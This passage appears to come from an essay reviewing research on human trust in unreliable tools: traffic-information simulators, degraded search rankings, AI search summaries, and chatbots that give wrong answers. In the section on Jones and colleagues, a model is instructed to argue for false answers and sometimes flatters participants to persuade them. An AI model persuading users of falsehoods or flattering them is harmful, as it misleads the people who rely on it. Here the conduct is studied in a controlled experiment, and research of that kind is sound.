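By Lee and Moray's rule, drivers should have wanted to take over only briefly. Among younger drivers, trust exceeded self-confidence by about 14 points after an accurate report and fell about two points below it after a harmful error. Among older drivers, trust went from about six points above self-confidence to about six points below it. So drivers came to prefer their own judgement after a harmful error, but only narrowly.

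Kantowitz and colleagues compare two ways people might react to a failure. They might give up at once, as most people do when a vending machine takes their money and delivers nothing. Or they might revise their opinion gradually, based on everything the system has done. The ratings fit the gradual pattern better, but drivers seem to have given the latest report a great deal of weight. One false report after 14 accurate ones lowers a system's record from 100% to 93%, while drivers' trust was nearly 20 points lower after a harmful error than after an accurate report. This comparison is only rough, because a trust rating isn't an estimate of accuracy.

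Sanchez (2006), in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, tested how the timing of errors affects trust. People drove a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision avoidance system. The more recent the system's errors were, the less people trusted it and the less reliable they thought it was. This would explain why people lose trust quickly after an error and regain it quickly after a run of good performance.

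Drivers in the simulator could recover in this way because they always found out within minutes what the traffic was really like on the roads they took. But each trip lasted only about half an hour, which is too short to test how well people keep watching a system over long periods.

### When accuracy falls further

Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz then tested less accurate information in another volume of the Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998). They recruited 48 drivers aged 18 to 35, who each made two trips through Seattle and two through an invented "New City". Each trip had seven links. All the reports were accurate on the first two trips. On the last two, one group got false reports about two of the seven links (71% accuracy) and the other about four (43% accuracy). The researchers fixed in advance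 the points in the trip where errors would occur, so, unlike in the earlier study, a driver's choice of route did not change how many errors they met.

The bonus now started at $15. Links off the best route cost between five cents and $2.14, and heavy traffic again halved what remained. Reports were free, but drivers had to request one before they could enter a link, so the study could measure how they felt about the system and how well they drove, but not whether they would have stopped using it.

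Drivers' trust in the system fell in both groups when the errors began, and fell further in the group with 43% accurate reports than in the group with 71% accurate reports. Accurate reports restored trust, though not always fully, and the recovery was smaller when errors were more common. In the 43% group, drivers' self-confidence came to exceed their trust in the system. Traffic matched drivers' expectations about as well with 71% accurate reports as with perfect ones, but not with 43% accurate reports. Penalties also rose when reports were inaccurate.

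This time drivers tolerated harmless errors no better than harmful ones. Average trust was 71.3 after a false report of heavy traffic and 68.8 after a false report of light traffic, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Federal Highway Administration report describes this result as more reliable than the earlier one, which was based on fewer observations and on errors that depended on drivers' routes. The report does not settle whether people judge a tool by how often it is wrong or by how much harm its errors do.

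Drivers asked for an average of 34.8 reports per trip when the system made errors, compared with 27.3 when it was accurate. The researchers saw this as a reasonable attempt to reduce uncertainty, but it was a weak form of checking because the extra reports came from the same faulty system.

The system reported traffic only as "light" or "heavy", so a coin toss would have been right half the time. Because the system was right only 43% of the time, a driver would have done better by believing the opposite of every report. The 43% group's collapse in trust was therefore justified, but it is weak evidence of how people treat a tool that is often wrong but still informative.

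*Driver Reaction to Unreliable Traffic Information*, a summary the US Department of Transportation issued for highway engineers in 1995, recommended that traffic information be more than 70% accurate. The experiments behind it tested accuracies of 43% and 71% but nothing in between, so the lowest accuracy drivers would accept could be anywhere in that range. The format of the information probably matters too. In another simulator study, cited in the Federal Highway Administration report, reduced reliability did less harm when the information was given as travel times than when it was given as the length of a traffic jam or the delay in minutes.

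Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of many experiments on automated diagnostic aids in 2007 and reached a similar figure. They estimated that people do worse with an aid than without one when its reliability is below roughly 70%. An aid could hardly make people do worse if they ignored it, so this is also evidence that people keep relying on aids, or at least giving them attention, after the aids stop being useful.

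But 70% can't be the right minimum for every tool. By the earlier formula, a tool that people use without checking breaks even when its reliability equals *L*/(*V* + *L*). For the office worker, who gains 30 minutes from a correct answer and loses 60 from a wrong one, that is 67%. She would need only 25% if a wrong answer lost her 10 minutes, and about 95% if it lost her 600. Wickens and Dixon's figure is best treated as a rough average for tasks like those in the experiments they combined.

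### Following an instruction that is plainly wrong

Drivers may follow a navigation aid they don't trust much, so some studies of traffic information, such as Fox and Boehm-Davis (1998), examine trust and compliance separately. Compliance can be very high after only a few correct directions. Kennedy, Bliss and Nunes, in *Impact of Device Reliability and Route Exposure on Navigational Performance*, describe an earlier simulator experiment in which an aid gave five correct directions and then an instruction to make an illegal left turn. Signs clearly prohibited the turn, but 79.5% of the drivers made it. Of those, 72.7% (about 58% of all participants) said they turned because the device had told them to.

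Reading a sign takes almost no effort, so the effort of checking can't explain why these drivers turned. But an illegal turn in a simulator has no real consequences, and some drivers may have noticed the sign and followed the aid because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. Drivers outside the laboratory have also followed navigation aids onto closed roads.

Kennedy and colleagues tested whether people adjust to a reliability figure they are given. Forty-one undergraduates drove a simulated ambulance on two runs, with three patients to pick up on each. The experimenters told them that the navigation aid was 75% reliable on one run and 95% reliable on the other. The figure had no significant effect on their speed, the distance they drove or how many pick-ups they completed. Thirteen ran out of time on the run with the 75% figure and eight on the run with the 95% figure, a difference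 that could be due to chance.

The aid's behaviour gave participants no reason to believe either figure. On both runs, its fourth direction departed from the route they had practised, but following it would still have got them to the right place. This may be why the stated reliability made so little difference, whereas one bad report in the Seattle simulator lowered trust immediately. The study had only 41 participants and no direct count of how often they obeyed the aid, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

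### Familiar and unfamiliar roads

In the route-guidance studies, drivers' trust recovered mostly because the next reports were accurate. The tool's usefulness didn't change between the error and the recovery, so the recovery isn't evidence that drivers thought its benefits outweighed its errors. The benefits could still explain why drivers kept using the tool long enough to see those accurate reports. Testing that would take an experiment like the one proposed earlier, which varies a tool's benefit while keeping its error rate fixed.

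The comparison between Seattle and New City comes closest. New City had the same road layout as Seattle, but the researchers rotated the map 90 degrees and used video from other parts of the region. The reports were equally accurate in both cities. A driver who knows Seattle should need the system less there.

| Measure | Seattle | New City | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
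| Reports requested per trip | 32.3 | 29.8 | No |
| Penalty per trip with accurate reports | $10.34 | $8.67 | Yes |
| Confidence in own ability, 0 to 100 | 76.6 | 71.7 | Yes |

Drivers trusted the system about equally in both cities, but were more confident in themselves in Seattle. They asked for at least as many traffic reports there, but even when every one was correct, they lost $1.67 more per trip than in the other city. The Federal Highway Administration report suggests that they relied less on the traffic reports because they had their own ideas about Seattle's traffic. If so, people accept less of a tool's advice when they think they can do without it, even if they consult it just as often.

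This is weak evidence about benefits, however. Drivers had to request reports in both cities, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have chosen to use the system. Their penalties were also only an indirect measure of how far they followed the reports, and the experiment didn't count how often they did so. Nor did their knowledge of Seattle help them, since they did worse there. The cities differed in how much drivers thought they needed the system, but the true benefit of following it may have been as large in Seattle as in New City.

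On the first and last trips, drivers kept to their planned route on only 48% of links in Seattle, compared with 67% in New City. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they preferred their own judgement in Seattle, since people who trust their own knowledge of a city would presumably stick to their plans more.

The report also concludes that errors did more harm in the familiar city, and Lee and See appear to cite this experiment for the same claim. The detailed results don't support it well. Errors reduced the gap between trust and self-confidence by about the same amount in both cities. Self-confidence overtook trust only in Seattle, but the two had started closer together there. Penalties rose less in Seattle when the reports became inaccurate, probably because they were already close to the maximum of $13. The safer conclusion is that drivers relied less on the system in a city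 they knew, whether or not the system made mistakes.

Older studies of familiarity had conflicting results. In 1991 Bonsall and Parry found that people followed route advice less as they got to know an invented road network. In the same year, Allen and colleagues found that familiarity had no effect on the routes people chose through a real network in southern California, though they suspected that even their "familiar" drivers may not have known the area well.

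One of the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues gives cleaner evidence that self-confidence matters. They randomly assigned some people to earn money for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the right answer, while others had to be within five or were paid according to their average error. The model was the same for everyone, and people's confidence in it hardly differed. Those with the easier target had not seen the model do any worse, but they were more confident in their own predictions (3.20 out of 5, compared with 2.67) and so were less likely to choose it. Like the comparison of the two cities, this changed how much people felt they needed the tool, but not how much time or effort it saved them, which is the benefit that users of search engines and chatbots are most likely to notice.

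## What searchers do when a search engine's results get worse

People use search engines many times a day, mostly to save time, and can switch to a rival in a click or two. If errors quickly drove people away from unreliable tools, searchers should be among the first to leave. Researchers have tested this by secretly making search results worse, both in laboratories and, in one case, for about a million people at once.

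### Trusting the order of the list

*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) tracked college students' eye movements as they used Google for ten search tasks. Some students saw the results in Google's order. For others, the researchers swapped the top two results or reversed the whole list. Students whose results were worse examined them more closely but still succeeded less often. They strongly favoured links near the top, even when their descriptions were less relevant than others on the page.

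*Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. None of the 22 participants suspected that anyone had altered the results. The average position of the links they clicked was 2.7 on normal lists and 4.0 on reversed ones. So they looked further down the reversed lists, but usually not as far as Google's highest-ranked results, which were now at the bottom.

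The pages with the top two results swapped give a clearer test. Independent judges rated how relevant each description was. When the judges rated the first link higher, students clicked only that link 15 times and only the second link once. When the judges rated the second link higher, students still clicked only the first link ten times and only the second seven times. Students generally looked at the top two descriptions about equally often, so they weren't choosing the first link just because they hadn't read the second.

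This was a reasonable way to search, because Google's first result is usually the best one and a two-line description is weak evidence that it isn't. A bad click also takes only a few seconds to undo, and opening a page is often the quickest way to check whether it is useful. The students' mistake was to keep giving so much weight to the order of the results when the results were plainly worse than usual.

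*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, 2018) repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany. Those with reversed lists looked at each results page for an average of 37.6 seconds, compared with 16.5 seconds for those with normal lists. As before, a result's position strongly influenced whether students looked at it. But its relevance now influenced their clicks more than its position did. On reversed lists, about half of the students' first clicks went to the bottom result, which Google had originally ranked first.

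The title suggests that people had become less trusting in the intervening decade, but differences between the two experiments could also explain the result. Most of the German students were studying library science or a related subject, and may have had lessons in web searching. They also had to use queries the researchers had written, so they could only respond to a poor list by reading further down, whereas the American students could type a new query. The German students themselves rated the relevance of the results after each task, when they already knew which pages had helped them. The replication is good evidence that people look harder at worse results, but with only about eight students in each group, it only weakly supports the claim that searchers have changed.

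### Working around poor results

When a search engine gets worse, people may keep using it because they can make up for its failings. Smith and Kantor (2008), in *User Adaptation*, asked 36 people to find good sources of information on 12 topics, using what they were told was Google. Everyone got normal results for the first four topics and the last four. For the middle four, one group still got normal results, another got lists that began at Google's 300th result, and a third usually got those low-ranked results but got better ones for an occasional query. Everyone earned $15, and the person who found the most good sources and the fewest bad ones would win another $40.

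The table shows how the performance of each group with degraded results changed between the first four searches and the middle four, compared with the change in the group that kept normal results. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Measure | Consistently poor results | Mostly poor results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good sources found per search | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| Minutes per search | +0.02 | −0.58 |
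| Queries per minute | +0.27* | +0.07 |
| Share of chosen sources that were bad | +22 points* | +12 points |
| Share of the good sources displayed that people chose | +38 points* | +37 points* |

Smith and Kantor conclude that people with degraded results were as successful as the others, and took no longer, because they changed how they searched. Those with consistently poor results entered queries faster. Both groups with degraded results were also more likely to pick out the few good sources that appeared. They may have been reading more carefully, or, as Smith and Kantor note, people with plenty of good results may have stopped once they had enough.

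The claim that they were equally successful is too strong. People found an average of 1.7 good sources per search, so 0.6 fewer would be a loss of about a third, and the experiment was too small to tell whether that loss was real. Among the sources chosen by people with consistently poor results, a larger share had nothing to do with the topic. Smith and Kantor take this as a sign that these people coped partly by lowering their standards. But these people didn't choose significantly more bad sources, so the share may have risen mainly because they chose fewer good ones.

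In some tasks, searchers can make up for a worse system with extra effort. In a 2001 experiment by Turpin and Hersh, which Smith and Kantor cite, people using a weaker search system answered as many questions correctly as those using a better one, but typed about three times as many queries.

Thomas, Scholer and Moffat (2013) found much less adaptation in *Fading Away*, which compared a commercial search system with a deliberately degraded version. People avoided choosing the poor results, but they looked no further down the list, rewrote their queries no more often and took about as long to finish. The two experiments' findings may differ because of how bad the results were in each. A list that starts at the 300th result may contain nothing useful, so the searcher has to try another query. The word "dilution" in the subtitle of *Fading Away* suggests that its degraded lists mixed poor results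 with good ones, in which case searchers could skip the poor ones in hardly any time.

Participants in these laboratory studies had agreed to use a particular system and could not switch to another. The studies therefore show how people cope with a worse tool, but not whether they would keep choosing it.

### A worse ranking for a million people

Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, studied people who were free to stop using the search engine. The experiment ran for 47 days in early 2011 on a large commercial search engine in the United States and involved 2.2 million users. About half of them got results from an older, inferior ranking program. A search for "yahoo email" on the normal version returned the right page first. On the worse version, the top three results were Yahoo's home page, a how-to article and a Wikipedia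 entry.

Over the whole experiment, people with the worse ranking used the search engine on only 0.3% fewer days than the others. The time between their first and last visits was no shorter, so there was no sign that more of them had abandoned it. However, most of them saw few bad results, so this doesn't show that people tolerate bad results. Nearly every query returned a different top ten, but the top three results, which get most of the clicks, often stayed the same.

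Song and colleagues therefore looked for people who had clearly been exposed to worse results. They identified about 450 queries for which the top three results had become much less relevant, and selected 5,134 people in the degraded group who first made one of these queries after the third week. This gave them three weeks of each person's earlier behaviour for comparison.

After seeing the bad results, these people made about 7% fewer visits per day and 9% fewer distinct queries. (Song and colleagues give slightly larger percentages because they divide by the later averages instead of the earlier ones.) On the worst days, they made about 20% fewer visits than similar people with the normal ranking. The number of distinct queries rose for about a week before it fell, which suggests that people first tried harder and then began taking some searches elsewhere.

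They also changed what they searched for. The share of their queries that were navigational, meaning searches for a particular site such as Facebook, rose by about a quarter. People who had made more than two of the affected queries visited only about 1% less often than those who had made one or two, a difference that could be due to chance, but their share of navigational queries was about 16% larger. Further bad results seem to have changed what people used the search engine for more than how often they used it. This would be a sensible response, because even a poor ranking can usually find a particular well-known site.

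Song and colleagues say they tracked users both during and after the experiment, but they report no results from after the normal ranking came back, so it isn't clear whether these people returned to their old habits. They also couldn't see whether people took their other searches to a rival search engine, asked someone else or gave up.

### When more use is a sign of failure

A search engine can get more queries because its results have become worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that gave some users in a Bing experiment very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked more advertisements because the ads now looked better than the ordinary results.

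Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the monthly number of queries into three parts:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose someone has 20 sessions a month and makes two queries in each, for a total of 40 queries. If the results get worse, she might need 2.4 queries per session and have only 19 sessions. Her total rises to about 46 queries, although she gets less from each one and uses the search engine less often.

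Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend judging changes mainly by sessions per user, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. A fall in queries per session is harder to interpret, because people may have found their answers sooner or given up. Even sessions per user can be misleading at first. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, the measure rose slightly for three days under the worse ranking, and a statistically significant fall took almost two weeks to appear.

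The same problem affects other research on reliance. In the driving simulator, people asked for more traffic reports when the reports were less accurate. An experimenter who only counted requests might have concluded that errors made drivers value the system more. To judge what people think of a tool from how often they use it, researchers also need to know how many attempts a task takes.

### Why people stayed

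Habit could explain why most people kept using the degraded search engine, and so could the effort of switching, even if that only meant changing a browser setting. But the bad results affected only some queries, and someone who had searched successfully for years would have been right not to change her opinion much after one or two failures. None of these experiments varied how hard it was to switch or how good the alternatives were, so we can't tell from them how much each explanation matters.

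They also provide little evidence about whether people accept false answers, because the researchers varied the relevance of the results, not their accuracy. Someone looking for Yahoo's email page can see at once that a Wikipedia entry isn't it. In the earlier formula for checking, *c* is then a few seconds and *d*, the chance of catching the error, is close to one. But a relevant page that gives the wrong date for a battle looks much like one that gives the right date, and finding the error would require checking another source.

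The usual measures of success can't detect this kind of failure either. Song and colleagues counted a query as successful if the user clicked a result and stayed on the page for more than 30 seconds. A query would have counted as successful even if the user spent a minute reading a false claim and believed it.

### AI summaries above the results

This limitation matters more now that search engines answer many questions themselves. In 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, AI-written summaries that appear above the ordinary results on many search pages. A searcher can read one and leave without opening any website.

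For the New York Times, the AI startup Oumi tested Google's AI summaries on 4,326 searches drawn from SimpleQA, a standard set of factual questions. The summaries were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when they used Gemini 2, and 91% of the time in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. But The Decoder reports that the linked sources failed to confirm 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February, which Search Engine Land explains as not fully supporting the answer. The share of all answers that were correct and fully supported by their links therefore fell from about 54% to 40%.

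Google told the newspaper that the study had "serious holes". In a passage about people manipulating the summaries, Popular Science's *Study* (2026) also quotes a Google spokesperson who called most of the examples "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". The objection has some merit, because test questions aren't a sample of what people ask. It is a good reason to doubt Popular Science's estimate of tens of millions of questionable answers an hour, which applies the error rate to all Google searches. It is a weaker reason to doubt the improvement from 85% to 91%, since both tests used the same benchmark.

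The sourcing figures may also sound worse than they are, because one unsupported claim can leave an answer without full support. If each claim independently had a 10% chance of lacking support, a seven-claim summary would have a 52% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

The improvement in accuracy could make people less careful, since they have less reason to check a more reliable tool. Checking is also less worthwhile because the links often fail to confirm even a correct answer.

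People spend time reading AI summaries. In *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed ten tasks with copies of Google results pages. On each page, they spent an average of 27 seconds looking at the AI summary and 15 seconds on the ten ordinary results, although the ordinary results contained nearly three times as many words. The copies left out the links in the summaries, and the researchers did not vary the summaries' accuracy, so the experiment measured attention but not how people respond to errors.

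Afterwards, 33 of the participants compared the summaries with the ordinary results. Fifteen found the ordinary results more trustworthy and 12 the summaries, while 15 found the summaries more useful and 12 the ordinary results. Only one participant clearly described the ordinary results as more trustworthy but the summaries as more useful, so these totals are weak evidence that people often prefer a tool they trust less because it is more useful. Most of those whose two answers differed were neutral on one question and had a preference on the other. Eight people mentioned a need to check the summaries.

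Outside the laboratory, people rarely follow the links that would let them do this. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of web browsing by 900 people in the United States. The participants clicked a source cited in an AI summary on only about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They also clicked fewer links on these pages than on pages without a summary, and were more likely to end their browsing session there.

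Some searchers may have checked the summary against the ordinary results below it, or against what they already knew. Google may also show summaries mostly for simple questions, which people would have settled quickly anyway. But the browsing records show that very few people open the cited sources, so even good sources rarely help searchers catch errors.

The Bing bug made people search again because they could see that they hadn't found what they wanted. A false summary could have the opposite effect, because someone who believes it has no reason to search again. She makes one query and leaves, as she would after a correct answer. She may also come back as often as a satisfied user, because she thinks the answer was correct. Sessions per user, which Kohavi and colleagues recommend, would then fail to reveal the error.

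Two experiments have tested whether AI search summaries change people's attitudes to the topics they search for. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports that they can. However, a change in attitude isn't necessarily a mistake, since a good summary should sometimes change a reader's mind.

*Can You Tell Me?* (2026) provides more direct evidence on acceptance. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about health using ordinary search results, results with an AI summary on top, or an AI assistant. Those who saw a summary with the wrong answer were less likely to answer correctly. Earlier research had found the same effect with featured snippets, the short extracts from web pages that Google shows above its results, so the problem isn't specific to AI. Participants opened few pages, probably because they could get a yes or no from the results page itself. They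 might have looked further if the questions had been about their own health. Still, a wrong summary can look as complete as a correct one, whereas the students with reversed lists could see that their results were poor and so looked harder.

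## Experiments with AI systems that give wrong answers

Several research teams have deliberately made AI systems give wrong answers to test whether people accept those answers and whether they still want to use a system they have seen fail. A chatbot can also argue for a false answer when someone doubts it.

### An adviser with a bad record

Cameron Jones and colleagues ran four of these experiments for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In the first, 123 undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They got only about half of the questions right. Each student then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an adviser that was really OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The instructions warned that the adviser might be wrong.

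Jones and colleagues told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation the student answered again and then saw the right answer. In the fifth conversation the model argued against the student's original answer.

Before the fifth conversation, students with the always-wrong adviser had seen it fail four times out of four. It still persuaded 61% of them in the fifth, compared with 80% for the adviser that had been right half the time and 95% for the one that had always been right. Yet when the researchers later asked students with the always-wrong adviser how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, their average answer was 2.5 out of 7.

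The 61% figure makes the always-wrong adviser look more influential than it was. Each student's fifth question was one they had been very unsure about, so many might have changed their answers anyway. Jones and colleagues put the chance of this at (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the student's original confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A student with no confidence would switch half the time, and one who was certain would never switch. Average confidence was about 0.21, which gives a chance of 40%, so the adviser's influence was nearer 21 percentage points. Its fifth answer was right for about half of the students, but they couldn't have known that. Going by its record, their best choice was to keep their original answer, since the adviser recommended the opposite.

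The conversations made students more confident but no more accurate. Across all three groups, average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% to 76%, while the share of right answers fell from 51% to 47%.

In the second experiment, 128 students did the same task without finding out the right answers. This time, 89% of those with the always-wrong adviser accepted its answer to the last question, as did 90% of those with the always-right adviser. Students with the always-right adviser thought it had said fewer false things than the other groups thought theirs had, but this had no visible effect on whether they accepted its next answer.

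The third experiment was the largest, with 420 students, and made persuasion much harder. For each student's last question, the researchers picked the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. They also assigned feedback at random and, for some students, replaced the conversation with a one-line hint. The table shows how many students switched to the wrong answer.

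| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser did at least as well as the always-right one (48% versus 38%). That difference could easily be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that people prefer bad advisers. With feedback, the always-wrong adviser's figure was 21%, not significantly higher than the roughly 3% who would have switched by chance.

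The feedback column shows that people relied more on the adviser with the better record, but everyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one. A good record led two thirds of students to abandon a correct answer they had been almost sure of. Students learned from the feedback which adviser to believe, but not how to tell a good argument from a bad one, as appropriate reliance requires.

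Feedback can't fully explain the results either, because students in the first experiment had it and most of them still followed an adviser they considered unreliable. They were very unsure of their own answers, whereas students in the third experiment were nearly certain of theirs and mostly resisted the advice. Lee and Moray found a similar pattern among plant operators, who used the automation when they trusted it more than themselves. Someone with almost no confidence in her own answer may therefore follow an adviser she barely trusts.

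People were better at spotting false arguments when they already knew something about the subject. Pooling their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the right answer than for a wrong one among people who had been 90% confident in their own answer, but only about one point more persuasive among people who had been 50% confident. This is little protection for someone who asks a chatbot because she doesn't know the answer. Confidence was also a poor guide to knowledge, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

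Catching an error didn't make people warier afterwards either. In the third experiment's early conversations, when the AI disagreed with students who got no feedback, they accepted 81% of the true answers it argued for but only 48% of the false ones. So students with the always-wrong adviser had often rejected its answers, yet they were no less likely to believe it on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

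In the fourth experiment, 263 people recruited online took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and learned the right answer after each question. On the first question, before they had seen how accurate their adviser was, they accepted GPT-5's answer in 83% of disagreements and a human adviser's in 50%. By the last question, they accepted GPT-5's answer in 90% of disagreements if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

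People held errors against the AI more than against a person, as they did in the experiments on algorithm aversion. But they had trusted the AI so much at the start that, even after it had been wrong half the time, it was still about as persuasive as a person who had always been right. This may be partly because the AI made better arguments. The human advisers often had to defend answers they didn't believe, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's.

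The high initial trust was reasonable. GPT-5 can answer questions like these correctly unless told to do otherwise, and people who had used such models before had reason to expect good advice. In these experiments, the model was instructed to persuade people of falsehoods. It sometimes flattered them, and was more persuasive when it did. A chatbot's ordinary mistakes may be less convincing. Participants also weren't paid for correct answers and weren't allowed to use outside sources, so they could check an answer only by thinking about it. Because they had to talk to the model, the experiments measured whether people accepted its answers but couldn't show whether anyone would have stopped using it.

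### A chatbot that people could ignore

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people that choice in three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. The experiments used seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

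Some participants had a chatbot beside each problem, which they could consult or ignore. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each problem, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, conducted in a laboratory, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 worked alone.

People with the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people who worked alone. Those who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

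Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. Across all three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they accepted that answer in 73% of cases, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. In another 20% they rejected it and got the problem right, and in 7% they rejected it but still got the problem wrong.

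The 73% probably includes some people who thought for themselves. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give without help, and those who worked alone got more than half of the problems wrong. Someone might have worked through a problem, reached the same wrong answer and then asked the chatbot, which confirmed it. She would count as having surrendered, although the chatbot hadn't changed her answer. A better measure of the harm is how far accuracy fell below that of people without the chatbot.

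The next table shows that comparison for the first experiment and for the third, in which 450 people took part online. About half of the participants in the third experiment earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The chatbot columns include problems on which people could have consulted the chatbot but didn't.

| Group | Right answers without the chatbot | With it, when it was right | With it, when it was wrong | With it, overall |
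| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | about 51% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

A chatbot that was wrong about half the time did not make people less accurate overall. In the unpaid groups, people did slightly better with it than without it, because they would have got more than half of the problems wrong by themselves. It was therefore reasonable to consult the chatbot, though not to accept so many of its wrong answers. Looking only at the wrong answers people accepted would lead to the conclusion that they should not have used it.

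Pay and feedback together helped people reject bad advice. The group that got both rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group that got neither, and followed slightly more of its right answers. A fixed habit of accepting AI answers can't easily explain this on its own. Shaw and Nave didn't test pay and feedback separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

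The improvement was also smaller than it looks. People with pay and feedback solved far more problems without the chatbot than the other group did, so following its wrong answers could lower their scores more. When the chatbot was wrong, they scored about 19 percentage points below what they achieved alone, compared with about 12 points for the other group. They caught more of the chatbot's errors, but many of the errors they missed were on problems they could have solved themselves. Each person attempted only one problem without the chatbot, so the exact gap is uncertain.

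In the second experiment, 485 people had either 30 seconds for each problem or unlimited time. Those with 30 seconds consulted the AI on 50% of the problems, compared with 54% for those with unlimited time, and the two groups followed about the same share of its wrong answers (72% and 75%). One might expect people in a hurry to consult AI more if they use it to save effort, but typing a question takes up part of the 30 seconds, so the chatbot may not have saved them much time.

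Again, people who said they trusted AI consulted the chatbot more and followed more of its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were better at resisting wrong answers. So were people inclined to think hard, both here and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. In those experiments, students who rated their own expertise in physics, logic or probability more highly were no better at resisting wrong answers.

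### Paying to use a tool that errs

Opening a chatbot was free in these experiments, so people had little reason not to try it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) put a price on using an AI tool. Their 577 participants, all adults in the United States, first watched the tool try to draw ten diagrams from someone else's written instructions. They saw it fail one, three or five times, then read a summary that included its error rate.

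Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. If it drew the diagram they needed, they won 50 cents. The computer picked a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Since the bid decided only whether they bought, not how much they paid, their best strategy was to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them. They bid from a fixed sum that everyone received, and could bid zero if they didn't want to use the tool.

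A risk-neutral person, who cares only about average winnings, would bid the prize multiplied by the chance of success. The table compares this value with the average bids.

| Errors in ten attempts | Risk-neutral value | Average bid | Bid as a share of that value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 | 60% |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 | 69% |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 | 84% |

People bid only slightly less for a tool that made more errors. Between one error and five, the value of using the tool fell by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only six cents. Bids were below the risk-neutral value at every error rate, so on average people were, if anything, too reluctant to use the tool, although their weak response to errors might look like overreliance on its own. They were most reluctant when the tool made the fewest errors. In the signal-detection experiment described earlier, people also made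 the poorest use of the aid when it was most reliable.

The bids match those of a risk-neutral person who expected the tool to succeed about 39% of the time before watching it, and who gave that expectation more than twice as much weight as the ten attempts she then watched. If participants reasoned this way, their opinion of AI in general mattered more than this tool's record. But people who weren't sure how to bid may instead have settled near the middle of the range, which ran from zero to just under 50 cents. Participants also had to write their own instructions for the tool, and may have doubted that they would do it well or thought the prize too small for the effort.

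Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complicated ones, since a tool that fails at easy things seems unpredictable. The bids hardly differed, at 23 and 25 cents. In questionnaires before and after, easy failures had a slightly worse effect than hard ones on how useful people expected AI to be. As in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people's stated views of the AI changed more than their behavior.

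### When an error comes and how bad it is

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) kept the number of errors fixed and varied their timing and severity. The study asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children from harmful pictures on social media. Each person saw an AI system classify 14 images. For most participants, the system made one mistake, flagging a harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. A separate group had already rated how serious each possible mistake would be.

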